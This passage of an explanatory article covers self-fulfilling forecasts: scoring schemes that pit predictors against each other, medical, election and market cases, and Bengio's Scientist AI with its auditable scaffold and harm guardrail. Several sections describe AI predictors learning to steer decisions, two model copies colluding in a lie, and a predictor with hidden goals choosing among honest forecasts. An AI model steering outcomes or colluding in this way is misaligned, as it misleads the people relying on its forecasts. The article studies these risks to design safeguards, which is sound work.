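An asymmetric score can solve the problem, but it gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, as the bonus for the bank's survival does. If the hospital adds a bonus to the score whenever a patient survives, the expected total is 0.68 plus 0.8 times the bonus with care, and 0.82 plus 0.1 times the bonus without care. Any bonus above 0.2 makes honesty the better choice here. With a bonus of 2, the expected total for an honest forecast always rises with the chance of survival, so the predictor never gains by hiding the better option.

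Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended this work in 2020 by letting the expert choose the action and paying the expert in proportion to how much the decision maker values the result. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also shows that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert for a broad class of preferences.

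These methods require the decision maker to put a value on every outcome. That is feasible when the only outcomes are survival and death, but AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can do it for everything a powerful system might affect. Hudson adds that an outcome might change the decision maker's values or ability to report them, and that a recommendation alone omits the probabilities, which may be useful in themselves.

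### Sometimes taking the worse option

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option. The decision maker chooses an option based on the final forecasts, and bets on the other options are void. Each trader's score is how much their forecast improved on the previous one.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market currently gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%. If she reports this, the company picks wind, and she scores zero because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to score 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with a 33% chance of a profit instead of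 40%. She wants the company to pick solar because the market was wrong about it, not because its outcome is easier to predict.

The problem comes from voiding the bets on options that aren't taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, changing the scoring rule doesn't always restore the incentive to be truthful. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty about every option strictly best only if every option has some chance of being taken. Otherwise, if two experts disagreed only about an option the company will never take, any given report would earn both the same expected score, so the same report would be best for both.

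The decision maker must also divide the score by the probability with which it chose the option it took. Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The division cancels these probabilities, so the predictor's expected total is the sum of its scores on both options, regardless of which one the hospital favours. Honest forecasts have an expected total of 1.50. Claiming that a patient who receives care has a 95% chance of death lowers it to 0.375.

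However, one in every hundred of these patients goes without care that the hospital knows would help, which causes about seven extra deaths per thousand patients. Lowering the probability reduces the deaths, but the hospital then tests the unfavoured option less often and multiplies each of those scores by a larger number. Hudson points out that a learning system needs more data as the probability falls. People may also be unwilling to carry out a terrible option when the random draw selects it.

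### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors the same questions and scoring each one relative to the others. With two predictors, A's score is its ordinary score on the option taken minus B's. With more than two, each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. In both cases, the scores add up to zero.

If the chosen option has a true probability q, the predictability part of the quadratic score is the same for both predictors. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the penalties for error:

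A's expected score = 2(p_B − q)² − 2(p_A − q)²

Making the world more predictable therefore gains A nothing. A can gain only by having a smaller error than B.

The decision maker also needs a rule for combining forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, it believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each option and then takes the option that looks best. In the hospital, this works as follows:

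| A's forecasts (with care, without) | B's forecasts (with care, without) | Hospital's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% | No care | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 90% | 95%, 90% | Care | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 90% | No care | −1.28 | 1.28 |

If both predictors claim that the care is useless, either one can gain 1.125 by telling the truth, because the hospital will then give the care and expose the other's error. A predictor that exaggerates a patient's chances without care gets the hospital to withhold it, but loses 1.28 because withholding care tests the claim.

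Hudson proves that with at least two predictors who all know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes its preferred action in every Nash equilibrium. In every equilibrium, all predictors are honest about that action, and none gains by lying about the other actions.

The proof begins with the fact that an honest predictor never expects a score below zero, since no forecast has a higher expected score than the truth under a proper score. Every predictor can therefore expect at least zero by being honest, and because the scores add up to zero, each expects exactly zero in equilibrium. If a lie led to the wrong action, some other predictor could expect a score above zero by being honest, so the forecasts would not be in equilibrium.

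Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score can do this, and concludes that developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

### What the decision rule has to do

Believing the most favourable forecast is risky if predictors make mistakes, because one over-optimistic predictor can determine the decision. The decision maker can average the forecasts instead. With two predictors, the theorem still holds under averaging if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

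With three predictors, averaging their forecasts can fail. Suppose care would lower a patient's chance of death from 40% to 20%, but all three predictors claim 100% with care and 40% without. If one of them switched to 0% with care and 100% without, the averages would move only to 67% with care and 60% without. The hospital would still withhold care, so no predictor can profit by changing its forecasts alone, though two could by acting together. The hospital could instead pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts, which would reward a single honest predictor whenever it was picked.

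None of these rules strictly rewards honesty about options that the hospital doesn't take. A rule that always picks an option on which the predictors disagree would do so, but only if all the predictors know the exact truth. Under this rule, if one predictor predicted 90% without care, another predicted 89.9%, and their predictions with care were the same, the hospital would have to withhold care.

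A better compromise is for the decision maker to choose at random among acceptable options. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on the randomisation, this makes honest prediction strictly best for every option that could be chosen. Unlike the rule of Chen and colleagues, this approach never requires the decision maker to risk a catastrophic option.

The options also need enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much he would enjoy each restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A predictor could forecast that he won't enjoy a restaurant, which leads him to order something cheap there and makes the forecast come true. Specifying every dish reduces this influence but creates many more options to compare. The diner could search 1,024 meals in ten rounds by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other. He could also search them in one round by asking a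 predictor which meal he will choose and then comparing that meal with all the rest.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions when it preferred their forecast outcomes.

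Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes using the logarithmic score, and deliberately let training account for each forecast's effect on the decision, which ordinary training would ignore. One group of models trained on their own scores. In a second group, each model trained against an identical copy of itself, and each update treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. In the last group, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, produced two different forecasts from one model, and training scored them against each other.

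The models without a competitor became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. A model that was badly wrong about an action had a growing incentive to keep the decision maker away from it, and less incentive to correct the forecast if the correction would make the decision maker more likely to choose that action. With either kind of competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

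In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Training with two different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than a stop-gradient on the decision, and the difference was statistically significant. Training against an identical copy had almost the same effect as the stop-gradient. This result makes sense because identical forecasts have a relative score of zero for every action, so a model gains nothing by changing the decision and only the incentive for accuracy remains.

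The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, switched to the quadratic score, added more predictors or first trained the models on historical data. They are good evidence that competition removes an incentive in the setting the theorem describes. But the simulation contained no people, no real events and no models that could reason about each other.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

When both of the hospital's predictors falsely claim that care is useless, they both score zero, the same as if they were honest. If they had some other reason to want the care withheld, they could lie without lowering their scores as long as both kept lying. Models from two rival companies might well abandon the lie to gain 1.125, but two copies of the same model might not. If a copy expects the other to match its report, it expects to score zero whatever it says, so the score gives it no reason to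 be honest. Holding the other copy's forecast fixed during training changes what training rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will treat that forecast as fixed when it reasons.

In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson was similarly unsure how training only on data that forecasts cannot affect could instil incentives that carry over to cases where forecasts do have effects. Oesterheld and colleagues were more hopeful about such training.

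The assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities is a more serious limit. Suppose both predictors know that patients on a standard drug have a 20% chance of dying. The chance on a new drug is 30%, but only A knows this, and B puts it at 50%. If both are honest, the hospital uses the standard drug and both score zero. If A claims that the chance on the new drug is 19%, the hospital uses the new drug. A's forecast is then off by 11 percentage points and B's by 20, so A gains 0.056 while the patients' chance of dying rises from 20% to 30%.

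Here the competition creates the incentive to steer, because A gains most from options that its rival understands badly. The solar trader had the same incentive. A commenter on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* saw this danger in markets where the organiser pays a subsidy. Traders in those markets in effect compete with the organiser's opening forecast, which may be worse for some options than for others. The commenter therefore thought it important that Hudson's scheme has no subsidy, but a badly informed rival creates the same incentive as a bad opening forecast.

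Hudson lists unequal information as an open problem, but a less worrying one when both predictors are part of the same model. The dropout experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the models became more accurate even though their paired forecasts differed. But random differences within one network are much milder than one company knowing about a drug trial that its rival hasn't seen. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning agents that each held different information relevant to a decision. They combined the agents' forecasts in a decision market with strictly proper scores, which means the decision maker must again sometimes take every option.

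### Many small traders

The hospital can ask about each option because it controls the decision. A newspaper doesn't control the thousands of depositors who read it and decide separately whether to withdraw their money. But it could print a forecast made by many people, none of whom can change the forecast much.

Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market of this kind. Each trader makes one forecast and receives an ordinary proper score for it. The market's forecast is the average, weighted by each trader's share w of the capital, and only this average affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, a trader's error in equilibrium is

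w × f′(p̂) × g(p) / g′(p)

where p is the trader's forecast and p̂ is the market's. This is the error of a single forecaster multiplied by w. A trader with 1% of the capital bears the full cost of an inaccurate forecast but moves the market only one-hundredth as far, so exaggeration gains very little.

For the bank, a single trader with all the capital would forecast a 100% chance of a run. With 100 equal traders, there is an equilibrium in which they all forecast about 90.7% and the resulting chance is about 90.4%. Two other equilibria are at about 59.5% and 9.7%. The market can therefore end up close to any of the three fixed points without any trader choosing it. A trader who expects the others to forecast 90% does best by forecasting roughly the same, so last week's price or a rumour could determine which forecast the traders settle on.

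The theorem assumes that every trader knows how depositors react. It doesn't show that an equilibrium always exists, or how traders would reach one over repeated rounds. A trader with a large share of the capital can also make the market forecast wrong while the small traders remain accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that people might then prefer to read the small traders' forecasts, but if everyone did, those forecasts would start to influence the outcome.

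Competition between a few predictors can determine which fixed point is reached, though for reasons unrelated to depositors' interests. Suppose the newspaper scores two predictors against each other and prints the average of their forecasts. If both forecast 90%, one can gain by switching to 10%. The newspaper then prints 50%, which is below the tipping point of 60%, so the chance of a run becomes 47.6%. That is closer to 10% than to 90%, so the predictor that switched wins. If both forecast 10%, a predictor that switches to 90% produces the same 47.6% and loses. The only equilibrium is for both to forecast 10%, which probably saves the bank.

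If the tipping point were 40%, both predictors in the same contest would forecast 90%. With the original 60% tipping point and three predictors, a predictor that changed its forecast alone would no longer move the average far enough to win, and 10%, 60% and 90% would all be equilibria.

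## Accurate forecasts that shaped outcomes in medicine, elections and markets

The bank and its depositors are invented, so it is easy to work out what each forecast would have done. Researchers who study real forecasts see only what happened after the forecast that was actually made. To show that the forecast was self-fulfilling, they also need to know what would have happened without it.

In a 1960s school experiment recounted by King and Mertens, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave pupils an intelligence test and told their teachers that it could predict which children were about to "bloom". They then named about 20% of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other pupils'. Only the teachers' expectations had differed systematically between the two groups, so the result is evidence of a self-fulfilling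 effect, although a later review warned against overstating its size.

Nobody could ethically run the same experiment with bad news, for example by telling doctors at random that certain patients will never wake up.

### When doctors act on a poor prognosis

As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*. Doctors often make that decision because they expect the patient to do badly. Suppose a test predicts that 100 coma patients will die, and doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, although five would have recovered with longer care. All 100 die, so the hospital records 100 correct predictions. The predictions were also honest in the fixed-point sense, because they matched what would happen once doctors acted on them.

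In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. They studied the records of 2,391 adults at one centre from 2010 to 2022 who were unresponsive after doctors had restarted their hearts. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with longer or more intensive treatment was uncertain. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists reviewed each case and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

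| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this estimate | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

These figures show how uncertain the prognoses were, but not that 913 people would have lived. The typical estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and their experience came partly from hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment. The timing is more worrying, because half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

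A better test is to follow patients whose treatment continues. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and none had treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. Within the first two weeks, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results from tests of reflexes, brain waves, nerve signals and a blood marker of brain damage. None of the 16 had a good outcome.

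This is good evidence that combined tests detect real brain damage and don't merely cause the deaths they predict. Sixteen patients is a small sample. Even if 17% of such patients could do well, a group of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. But Goetze and colleagues cite two larger studies, from South Korea and Italy, that found no false alarms for any recommended pair of tests. In Italy, doctors did not withdraw treatment.

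Single and early tests were less reliable. If doctors had relied on each patient's first brain-wave recording instead of the last one within two weeks, they would have wrongly given a poor prognosis to 10% of those who did well. Fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had two unfavourable results, so the combined tests missed most of them. The danger of a self-fulfilling prognosis is therefore greatest for patients whose results are unclear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* examined hospital records and found that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of such patients.

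### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Statistical models can cause similar harm even when doctors use them correctly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond better to radiation.

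Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated everyone. The model, trained on the hospital's records, predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Ranking score |
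|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, with everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After the model, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The ranking score is the area under the curve (AUC), the most common check on such models. It is the probability that the model gave a random survivor a more favorable forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients the model ranked lower now do even worse, so its ranking fits the outcomes better.

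Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simplified hospital. It has two types of patient and one treatment, which it previously gave to everyone or to no one. It now treats only one type, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither type and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the model's ranking score never falls, whether its ranking was originally good or bad.

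A higher score can also be a sign of success, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Earlier policy | Ranking score afterwards | If the hospital now treats patients with a good prognosis | If it now treats patients at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Rises | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Falls | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Rises | Benefit | Harm |
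| Treat no one | Falls | Harm | Benefit |

Suppose a model correctly gives half of a clinic's patients a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half 10%. The clinic starts giving the high-risk patients a drug, which halves their risk to 15%. The model's ranking score falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A clinic that relied on the score might stop using a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

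Checking calibration, by comparing forecasts with outcomes, is more informative. It would reveal a problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive when only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each type of patient, the treatment stays the same or makes no difference. In their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed no outcomes, and they conclude that it is useless for deciding treatment.

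But hospitals check calibration much less often than ranking, and many experts recommend updating a model when its performance drops. If the hospital retrained the radiotherapy model on the new records, the model would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours. That is still below the 60% threshold, so the hospital would keep withholding treatment and 30% of these patients would survive. The model would now pass both checks, and only a comparison with the older survival figures would reveal the 20 extra deaths.

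A hospital's earlier treatment policy can even determine which of two honest forecasts it gets. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 40% predicted survival instead. A hospital that has always treated fast-growing tumours learns to predict 50% survival, so it keeps treating them and the forecast is accurate. A hospital that has never treated them learns to predict 30%, so it keeps withholding treatment and its forecast is also accurate. Both forecasts are fixed points because each leads to the treatment decision that makes it accurate.

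Such a forecast can also prevent a hospital from noticing medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to deny ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improved enough to save those patients, the hospital would have no new evidence of it, because none of them would receive the treatment.

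Van Amsterdam and colleagues used theory and simulations, not patient records. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the ranking score by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Good accuracy can therefore hide harm under ordinary conditions, but the study doesn't measure how often this happens in real hospitals. Their example does reflect real practice, since doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

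They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Developers could also predict survival both with and without treatment, much like the conditional forecasts that Hudson studied. Those predictions require large randomised trials or records that capture every important reason why some patients received treatment and others didn't.

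### What is wrong with a true prophecy

Critics usually object to the results of self-fulfilling predictions, such as the defaults that a lender's forecast helps to cause. King and Mertens argue that these predictions have a problem apart from their bad outcomes: they hide their own mistakes and attract little scrutiny, so nobody has to answer for the result.

Some software tells police where to expect crime. If the police send extra patrols to an area it flags, officers will record more offences there, even if no more offences take place. The software will then have correctly predicted the number of recorded offences, and the police may take this as proof that it correctly predicted crime.

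Mertens, writing as Mayli M. in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, extends the argument to coma patients who would have died anyway. She calls a self-fulfilling prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it brings about an outcome that would have happened regardless. Merton's definition excludes operative predictions because the original belief was true, but Mertens includes them because the prediction still caused the death. She compares such a patient to a boxer killed by a blow shortly before his heart would have failed.

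Her stronger argument is that doctors can't learn from their mistaken predictions. In the example of the 100 coma patients, 95 predictions were operative and five were transformative, but doctors can't identify the five mistakes because all 100 records look the same. This is a good reason to worry about the practice of acting on such predictions, but it doesn't show that doctors wronged the other 95 patients. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes*, which Mertens wrote with King and others, accepts that withdrawing treatment can be a highly reasonable decision in the interests of a patient and family.

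Mertens also claims that self-fulfilling prophecies make it "impossible to distinguish our successes from our failures". This is true of a hospital that always withdraws treatment after a bad result and looks only at its own records. It is too strong as a general claim, because doctors can learn from similar patients whose treatment continued, as in the German study.

The problem could grow if AI systems learn from deaths that earlier predictions helped to cause. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those outcomes less weight in training. This would help but also introduce a bias. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors withdraw treatment based on clinical signs, so the remaining patients aren't representative of the whole group.

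### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, according to Good Authority. She lost, and some people wondered whether the forecasts had persuaded her supporters that she didn't need their votes.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that election forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. In one experiment, a national sample saw a forecast of a hypothetical race. According to a summary also titled *Projecting confidence*, some people saw a candidate's chance of winning, while others saw the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. Those who saw the chance of winning were much more certain that one candidate would win, a difference far too large to be due to luck.

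A candidate's chance of winning can look very different from her expected share of the vote. If her forecast share in a two-candidate race is 52%, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for her vote share will expect a landslide.

The evidence on voting itself is weaker. The Pew Research Center describes the test as a behavioural economic game, in which people voted less often when the forecast was very high or very low. This shows that a forecast can affect a choice that resembles voting, but real voters also hear from campaigns, friends and family, and may feel a duty to vote. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* acknowledges that the research can't definitively establish whether forecasts played a decisive role in 2016.

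Lower turnout doesn't by itself make a forecast self-fulfilling. If the same fraction of each candidate's supporters stays at home, the result doesn't change. If the favourite's supporters stay at home more often, the forecast works against itself. Nearly 8% of them would have to stay at home to turn a 52% to 48% win into a tie, assuming all the other candidate's supporters still voted. In a race of 50.5% to 49.5%, about 2% would be enough. A modest effect on turnout could therefore decide a close election but not most others.

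A forecast can also influence one powerful person. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of mostly anecdotal cases, includes a newspaper's account of James Comey, then FBI director. Days before the 2016 election, Comey told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that assuming she would win was a factor in that decision. Experiments on ordinary voters can't measure this kind of influence.

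According to a result from Simon's work on elections, quoted in the same collection, at least one correct public forecast always leaves the winner unchanged. Suppose candidate A would win if nobody published a forecast, and that a forecast of a tie would not change anyone's vote. A's share would then be above 50% after a forecast of 50%. If her share changes smoothly with the forecast, Simon's existence proof applies between 50% and 100%, so some forecast in that range is correct, and A wins when it is published. A pollster who always published such a forecast would avoid choosing the winner, but would need to know both how voters react and who would have won without a forecast.

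### Warnings, prices and fake polls

According to a forecast from the summer of 2014, there could be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower, but the forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without further action. People later credited it with helping to trigger the international response that contained the epidemic. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* suggests that the warning may have helped to prevent what it described. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the same epidemic without the warning.

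Forecasts can move market prices more visibly. In one case from the collection, a little-known firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently fake, that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan's 2018 Senate race. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. That price is a rough forecast of her chance of winning, so the case shows one apparent forecast affecting another. It doesn't show an effect on the election, although Kid Rock said afterwards that he would take a "hard look" at running.

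The Black-Scholes formula, which calculates what a financial option should cost, may have had a more lasting effect. One commenter on the collection says option prices varied widely before the formula was published and moved towards its values once traders had it. Another repeats a possibly apocryphal story that prices already roughly matched it. Even if prices did converge, traders might have been correcting earlier mispricing, so the convergence alone doesn't show that the formula was self-fulfilling.

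A warning can fulfil itself by one measure and defeat itself by another. Suppose investment funds have enough money for ten projects, with returns of 12%, 11% and so on down to 3%, for an average of 7.5%. A famous investor warns that the funds are a bad bet, and half the money leaves. The price of shares in the funds falls, as the investor predicted. But the managers now pay for only the best five projects, so the average return rises to 10%, and the warning looks wrong when judged by later returns.

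### Measuring the influence of AI forecasters

The studies of pupils, coma patients and voters did not involve AI forecasters. The tests of AI forecasters on past Polymarket questions could not measure influence, because the events were already over. Clinical prediction models are a closer comparison, since hospitals may base treatment on the models' forecasts.

Developers could measure a public AI forecaster's influence the way van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals. The newspaper's AI could make forecasts for many similar banks, and the newspaper could print a random half of the forecasts. If bank runs were more common among the banks with printed forecasts, the forecasts would have caused the difference. The counterfactual oracle already withholds some answers at random, so it would produce the same comparison.

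This would detect a large effect quickly, but detecting a small one would take many more cases. If printing forecasts raised the average chance of a run from 20% to 22%, the newspaper would need about 3,300 banks in each half before the difference reached twice its standard error. Widely used medical and credit models may handle that many similar cases, but there are far too few national elections, so a small effect of forecasts on them would be very hard to detect.

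## Scientist AI and the choice among honest predictions, 2025 and 2026

Withholding a random half of an AI's forecasts can reveal its influence only once people are using the AI. Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who founded LawZero, wants to build a predictor whose training gives it no reason to steer events in the first place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and his co-authors released in February 2025, proposed a system called Scientist AI. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its designers want scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build smarter systems safely. They also want it to serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action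 if the risk is too high.

### One valid answer to every question

Bengio and his co-authors conceded in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. They called it "critical" that the system have only one valid probability for each question, because an AI with hidden goals could otherwise use that freedom to shape events.

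However, they most closely analysed a different kind of freedom, which arises when a question's condition is impossible. A conditional probability is the chance that both the event and the condition occur, divided by the chance that the condition occurs. If the condition is impossible, both numbers are zero and any answer fits. For example, if someone asked how likely a run is at a bank that both has and hasn't closed, training could not rule out any answer. Their remedy was to reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable conditions. This doesn't help the newspaper, because its question about the bank is consistent and still has three honest answers.

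For self-fulfilling forecasts, they borrowed the counterfactual oracle's approach, in which the user asks for the probability assuming that the answer has no influence. They added a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people this answer would cause harm. As with the oracle, the answer can still be wrong once people read it.

### Learning from claims without believing them

A formal safety case by Bengio and colleagues followed in 2026, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises it for a general audience. Their predictor, written Q, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is what prior probabilities become after someone updates them on a body of data:

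Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed set of n records, and the left side is the probability of y given x.

Before training, a program relabels the data. It records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. Suppose 10% of banks are insolvent, and a rumour of insolvency circulates about 60% of the insolvent banks and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 banks, the rumour would circulate about six insolvent ones and 18 sound ones, so a predictor given only the rumour should put the chance of insolvency at 25%. A language model that learned to imitate the rumour would repeat that the bank is insolvent.

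Whenever a record reports a claim, the training procedure must include its truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Users can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what a person would say about it.

The team also uses the posterior as its standard of honesty. The posterior may be wrong if the data are misleading, but it includes no separate policy about what to report. It therefore meets the stricter definition of honesty given earlier, which excludes any preference about an answer's effects. A trained network only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions people ask, and they prove that answers with unwarranted confidence then become vanishingly rare.

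Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this guarantee is one-sided. The system might answer "unknown" to something it could have deduced, but people could trust a confident "true" or "false". Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies within some range. The claim that it does is either true or false, even though the harm itself is uncertain.

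### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

A predictor whose forecasts influence events needs a way to represent the act of publishing a forecast. Bengio and colleagues use the "do" notation of causal modelling, in which do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X equals x. A reader who sees a 90% forecast in a well-informed newspaper may suspect that the bank was already in trouble, but an editor who decides to print 90% learns nothing about the bank's accounts from that decision and should expect only that depositors will react. The design therefore requires that intervening on a forecast change the predictor's answers about the future but never about the past.

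Let y be a run on the bank, x the available information and Q̃ the published forecast. If Q is accurate, it gives a 24.6% chance of a run under do(Q̃ = 30%), and repeating the query for every other possible published forecast gives the whole reaction function f. Each query has a single correct answer. While Q learns these answers, no training signal flows back through the published forecast, as with a stop-gradient.

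A question that doesn't mention publication also has one correct answer, but that answer may not be fit to print. If the prior treats every printed figure as equally likely, the posterior chance of a run is the average of f, which is 48.9%. Printing 48.9% would change the chance to 46.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a consistency condition for any forecast q that the system releases:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

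This is the fixed-point condition, f(p) = p, in causal notation. They acknowledge that several forecasts may satisfy it, or none.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the accurate evaluation of such what-if questions as an open problem, and small errors could matter a lot. If Q underestimated the chance of a run by 2.5 percentage points at every printed figure, it would miss the fixed points at 60% and 90% and find only one, at 6.3%, so nobody at the newspaper would learn that there had been a choice.

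### Outer code makes the choice

In this design, the predictor predicts what each candidate forecast would cause, and a separate program, the scaffold, selects which one to release. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people audit. These can include how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition, how well calibrated the predictor is on the fixed data, and how much harm the predictor estimates each candidate would cause.

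In the bank example, all three fixed points meet the condition exactly and come from the same predictor, so only expected harm can separate them. A scaffold that selects the lowest chance of a run prints 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, picking the least committal prediction about the future. On a yes-or-no question, that is the fixed point nearest 50%, so the newspaper would print 60%. Both rules are explicit and easy to audit, but a run is six times as likely under the second.

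If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but this choice can be arbitrary. The health agency runs its vaccination campaign only when the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. A forecast of 50% leads to no campaign and an 80% chance of an outbreak, so it misses by 30 points. A forecast of 51% triggers the campaign, which lowers the chance to 20%, so it misses by 31. The scaffold would publish 50%, and the campaign would not run. If the agency acted on any forecast above 49%, the closest forecast would trigger the campaign. A scaffold that prioritized reducing expected harm would trigger the campaign in both cases, though its forecast would be off by one more point in the first.

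### When the guardrail withholds a forecast

The scaffold can also release nothing. People first define a harmful event H. The guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates, then compares the odds of H if the forecast goes out with the odds if it doesn't. It withholds the forecast if the logarithm of the odds would rise by at least a set threshold, α. For a bank with a 20% chance of a run when no forecast appears, a threshold of 0.5 gives the following results:

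| Candidate forecast | Odds of a run | Factor compared with no forecast | Rise in log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 1 | – | – |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.44 | 0 | Release |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 6 | 1.79 | Withhold |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 36 | 3.58 | Withhold |

The guardrail blocks both of the forecasts that would make a run more likely, as long as Q has estimated the depositors' reaction correctly.

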